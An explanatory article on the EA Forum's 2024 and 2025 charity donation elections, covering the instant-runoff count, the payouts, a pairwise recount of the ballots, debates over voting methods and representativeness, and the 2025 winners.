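Near the end of the election, CEA offered to match another $5,000, using money left over from its events budget. Donors had already used up the first match, but the organisers estimated only a 20 percent chance that they would use up the second, so a late gift was much more likely than an early one to draw extra money from CEA. The organisers later found a mistake in the matching calculation and raised the payouts, which came to $25,599 in total.

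Rethink Priorities received $9,484, AWF $8,271 and the Shrimp Welfare Project $7,844. Only 359 ballots still counted at that point, because the other 126 voters had ranked none of the three. One commenter was surprised that so many had no preference among the leading charities, and suspected that some had voted early and never returned.

Each remaining ballot was therefore worth about $71, and the payouts imply final totals of 133, 116 and 110. AMF was the last charity eliminated. *2024 Donation Election Results* lists how many of AMF's ballots passed to each winner, and subtracting these from the final totals shows how close the three winners were before AMF's elimination.

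| Winner | First choices | Before AMF dropped out | From AMF | Final ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | 32 | 106 | 27 | 133 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 60 | 105 | 11 | 116 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 36 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

Nearly all of Rethink Priorities' lead came from AMF's supporters. Without their 48 ballots, it would have received about $760 less, and the other two winners would each have received between $370 and $390 more.

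Jason had anticipated this. When the leading charity in one cause area drops out, its supporters may be reluctant to help a rival cause, and an organisation that works across several causes is an attractive compromise. Rethink Priorities was raising money for projects on fungal diseases, humane pesticides and public attitudes to AI sentience, among other things, so supporters of almost any cause could hope that some of the money would go to their cause. It was the most common fourth choice on the ballots, and about three-quarters of its final total came from people who had ranked something else first.

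This advantage was greatest with three winners. If CEA had continued the count, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have dropped out next, most of its ballots would have gone to AWF, and AWF would have beaten Rethink Priorities. Jason, writing four days before the close, thought that stopping at five winners would have represented voters better. At that point, it would have added AMF and PauseAI US to the winners.

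## After the 2024 vote: the recount, the money raised and the 2025 election

Some critics wanted CEA to abandon instant-runoff voting regardless of how many winners the election had. The most persistent was the commenter Jonathan B, who called it "a broken system" on Tremlett's discussion thread in November 2024 and again asked CEA not to use it a year later.

His objection was that each round counts only the top remaining choice on each ballot. A charity that nearly everyone likes but few people put first can drop out early, before it benefits from anyone's lower rankings. Suppose that 100 people vote, and that Nets, Hens and Labs are competing for a single prize:

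| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Nets | Hens | Labs |
| 35 | Labs | Hens | Nets |
| 25 | Hens | Nets | Labs |

Hens has the fewest first choices and drops out. Nets then beats Labs by 65 to 35. But 60 voters prefer Hens to Nets, and 65 prefer Hens to Labs. Hens finishes last even though it is the pairwise winner, the candidate that beats every other in a two-way comparison.

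Instant-runoff voting protects against the simplest kind of vote-splitting, in which two similar charities divide the same supporters. When one is eliminated, its ballots can transfer to the other. But a charity can be eliminated before it receives any transfers, and this risk is greater when there are dozens of candidates.

Another voter, Jonathan B, suggested approval voting or STAR. Under STAR, voters score every candidate, the two with the highest totals go to a runoff, and the winner is the one that more voters scored above the other. He also mentioned Ranked Robin, which keeps ranked ballots but elects the candidate that wins the most two-way comparisons. He leaned towards scoring because ranking 39 charities is tedious. But he noted that STAR was meant for elections with one winner, and he was unsure how well it would resist tactical voting with three winners.

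Kenneth Diao, also a voter, cited Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no ranked method can meet a short list of reasonable conditions when there are three or more candidates. The theorem does not apply to methods that use scores. But with scores, supporting a second choice can help eliminate a voter's first choice, a problem CEA had already encountered with its points ballot in 2023.

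Jason replied that a donation election has different purposes from a political one. He said that encouraging discussion and finding out what users prioritise were probably more important than where this particular money went, and that running totals and changeable votes kept people engaged. Jonathan B still thought it better to count everyone's preferences than to discard some of them. If the data matter most, the official method matters less, because CEA publishes the anonymised ballots and anyone can recount them, though most users will only ever see the official totals.

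The length of the ballot may be a bigger problem for the data. Jason spent five to ten minutes on a first ranking in 2024, and suggested showing each voter only 8 to 12 of the candidates. About a quarter of the voters would then consider each charity carefully, rather than all of them considering it briefly.

### Recounting the 2024 ballots

Jason also suggested testing the objection on the 2024 ballots. Jonathan B did this in December 2025, in the comments on *Giving Season 2025 Announcement* (Tremlett, 2025), by comparing the charities two at a time. The top three charities were the same, but in a different order. The Shrimp Welfare Project won 50.3 percent against Rethink Priorities and 50.9 percent against AWF, while AWF won 50.2 percent against Rethink Priorities. All three won 55 to 57 percent against Wild Animal Initiative.

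Three ways of counting the same ballots therefore produce three different leaders:

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official count, stopping at three | Rethink Priorities | AWF | Shrimp Welfare Project |
| Elimination down to one winner | AWF | Rethink Priorities | Shrimp Welfare Project |
| Two-way comparisons | Shrimp Welfare Project | AWF | Rethink Priorities |

Like Hens in the example, the Shrimp Welfare Project would have been eliminated next, even though it beat each of the other two charities head to head. So the flaw Jonathan B described was present in the 2024 ballots, but it did little harm because all three received money.

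The margins were also tiny. Only 359 people had ranked any of the three, so the shrimp charity's lead over Rethink Priorities was about two ballots, and AWF's was one or two. A few voters could have reversed the order by changing their minds, so this evidence doesn't establish a true winner among the three.

Jonathan B knew of no established way to turn two-way results into payouts. He tried adding up each charity's percentages against the other two and dividing by three:

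| Charity | Official payout | Alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | $9,484 | $8,490 | −$994 |
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $8,271 | $8,473 | +$202 |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | $7,844 | $8,636 | +$792 |

This would have moved about 4 percent of the fund. Rethink Priorities would still have received $17 more than AWF, even though AWF had beaten it, because Rethink Priorities lost to the shrimp charity by a smaller margin. Jonathan B himself wrote that the method made little difference in this election.

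### Whose views did the vote measure?

Aaron Bergman thought nearly all the value of the 2024 election lay in its message to Open Philanthropy, and he treated the result as the view of "consensus EA". A user called ethai doubted that people who happened to be on the Forum for two weeks could represent the movement. Climate change, for example, tends to get more support in surveys of the whole movement than among the highly engaged people who read the Forum.

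ethai had written the appeal for Giving Green, a climate charity, but had not voted for it, partly because it was bound to lose. Only four people had. Jason urged ethai to vote honestly for the sake of the data, since the ballot would pass to the next choice anyway.

Jason's worry about uneven campaigning came partly from a giveaway on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, where animal advocates had seemed quicker than others to claim money. Jason tentatively suggested a threshold of 1,000 or 2,000 karma for the separate results. Cheng thought the cut-off date for accounts was a moderately high bar, because casual readers tend not to create accounts, but she also thought the karma comparison would be interesting.

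The cut-off does not stop charities from rallying supporters who already have accounts. In 2025 an anonymous user reported a couple of cases of "vote brigading", the organisers' term for mobilising blocs of voters in ways the rules forbid. Tremlett cancelled some votes and let those voters vote again. The ranking changed only slightly, and Tremlett accepted most of the blame for not reminding late-joining charities of the rules often enough.

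A comparison by karma would help with Jason's worry but not ethai's, because high-karma users are probably even less typical of the movement than other voters.

It is also unclear how closely people's votes matched their considered views. Jason's top-ranked charities were not the ones Jason had last donated to. One possible reason is that people might be more cautious with their own money. Another is that they might want to give every cause something when the money is mostly other people's. Another voter, who had ranked Wild Animal Initiative and the Arthropoda Foundation highest, estimated about a 75 percent chance of changing those top choices after more reading.

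Zachary Brown, who gave to the 2025 fund, was more optimistic about the voters' judgement and mentioned the Condorcet jury theorem. In the theorem's simplest form, voters choose between two options. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and judges independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. Forum voters chose among dozens of charities and could see the running totals and read each other's arguments, so the theorem offers only weak support for his optimism.

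### Money raised outside the fund

Tremlett estimated that organisations raised between $130,000 and $150,000 as a result of posting on the Forum during the 2024 season. That is five to six times the election fund. The announcement does not explain how CEA calculated the estimate.

A single gift made up at least 60 percent of that sum, if CEA's estimate included it. Greg Colbourn, who had defended PauseAI against its critics on the Forum, gave PauseAI US one bitcoin through Manifund. PauseAI US's donation record lists the gift as $90,000, about three and a half times the election fund. Colbourn almost certainly gave it in November 2024, because Jason referred to his support on the fundraising page while the election was still running.

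It is hard to know how much credit the Forum deserves for Colbourn's donation. Colbourn wrote that a global moratorium on advanced AI was almost the only way to survive the next five to ten years, and didn't mention the election. The other eleven donations to the appeal totalled $10,000.

The vote influenced at least one donation. On PauseAI US's fundraising page, Jason reported increasing a donation because the group had more votes than any other charity working on existential risk. Jason took this as a sign of broad support, which complemented the large gifts from a few committed donors.

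### The 2025 election

CEA held a third election from 24 November to 7 December 2025, with the same counting method and another $5,000 match. Tremlett and Valerie (2025), in *Meet the Candidates*, listed 48 charities, nine more than in 2024. But only 314 people voted, fewer than in either earlier election, and 44 donated. The fund came to about $15,200, roughly 40 percent less than in 2024. Tremlett (2025), in *Donation Election 2025 Winners*, announced these results:

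| Winner | Payout | Share of fund |
|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | $6,693.75 | 44% |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | $4,259.66 | 28% |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $4,259.66 | 28% |

AWF won a share for the third year in a row. Rethink Priorities missed out for the first time, and AMF, the last charity eliminated in 2024, won one.

Tactical voting may have helped AMF. One person added it to their ballot after looking at the running totals. Another, who identified with an older form of effective altruism, found the list of leaders "somewhat disturbing and disappointing". Someone replied that strategic voting by global health supporters had at least got AMF onto the list.

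AMF had a funding gap of $462 million, partly because the Global Fund and other partners had cut their spending. At $2 per net, AMF's prize would buy about 2,100 nets. The Shrimp Welfare Project expected existing donors to cover its core plans and wanted extra money for more ambitious work, such as finding a machine that both stuns and kills shrimps. One voter put AWF first partly because the fund already supported the Shrimp Welfare Project.

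Three AI safety organisations were candidates, and none won money. Apart Research wanted to run more hackathons and hire staff, among other things. MATS put the cost of one more fellow at $40,800, nearly twice the figure it had given in 2023. That was far more than the whole election fund. Forethought, which studies problems such as AI-enabled coups, wanted $3.9 million to hire researchers and extend its funding to mid-2027.

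When one voter checked the running count, Forethought was in the top six, but the voter ranked it below three of the others because they doubted that extra money for AI safety would do much good. Another voter worked on existential risk but favoured animal charities, because AI safety and biosecurity were relatively well funded. One of Forethought's supporters was impressed by its research agenda. Another thought AI might become powerful enough to overturn the assumptions behind every other cause.

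Voters who wanted grantmakers to choose AI risk projects for them could pick Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which had made six grants that year to reduce risks from AI and nuclear weapons. The 2024 list had no such fund. Longview's fund did not win either, so the lack of one in 2024 is probably not the main reason that AI safety won nothing that year.

PauseAI US did not take part. CEA had invited it, but Elmore was short of time and did not consider the election a high enough priority. She said she had not stayed out on principle.

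One of the longer arguments on the 2025 discussion thread was about the Arthropoda Foundation. Nick Laing, a doctor who runs an organisation in Uganda, worried that a small group of people held overlapping roles at Arthropoda, Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities. Most had been animal advocates before they began this research, and Laing feared that their background would bias the work.

Abraham Rowe, who had helped found Arthropoda but was no longer involved, replied that there was probably less than a 30 percent chance that insects have experiences that matter morally. Rowe would have preferred to find good arguments for ignoring insects, because that would make other animal work much easier. One of Arthropoda's leaders agreed that the overlap was extreme, but said that few people were willing to take these jobs. The same leader said that Arthropoda's research is mostly about how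 to improve insects' welfare in case they are sentient, rather than whether they are.

Voters also disagreed about how to vote when the results would determine payouts and be published as rankings. One voter gave some preference to smaller global health charities to draw attention to them, even though that voter's top choices had no chance of winning. Another objected that a vote should express a real preference about who wins, and that a comment would send a clearer signal. The first voter replied that people might look at the rankings without reading every comment, and that the top choices were sincere anyway.

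One commenter proposed reserving about 10 percent of the next fund for the best finisher in any major cause area without a winner, and for the small charity that lasted longest in the count. In 2024, AMF would have qualified as the last charity left in global health, and PauseAI US as the last in risk reduction. The commenter hoped this would give almost everyone a contest they cared about and produce better information about each cause. Ten percent of the 2025 fund was about $1,500, so the three winners would have lost little.
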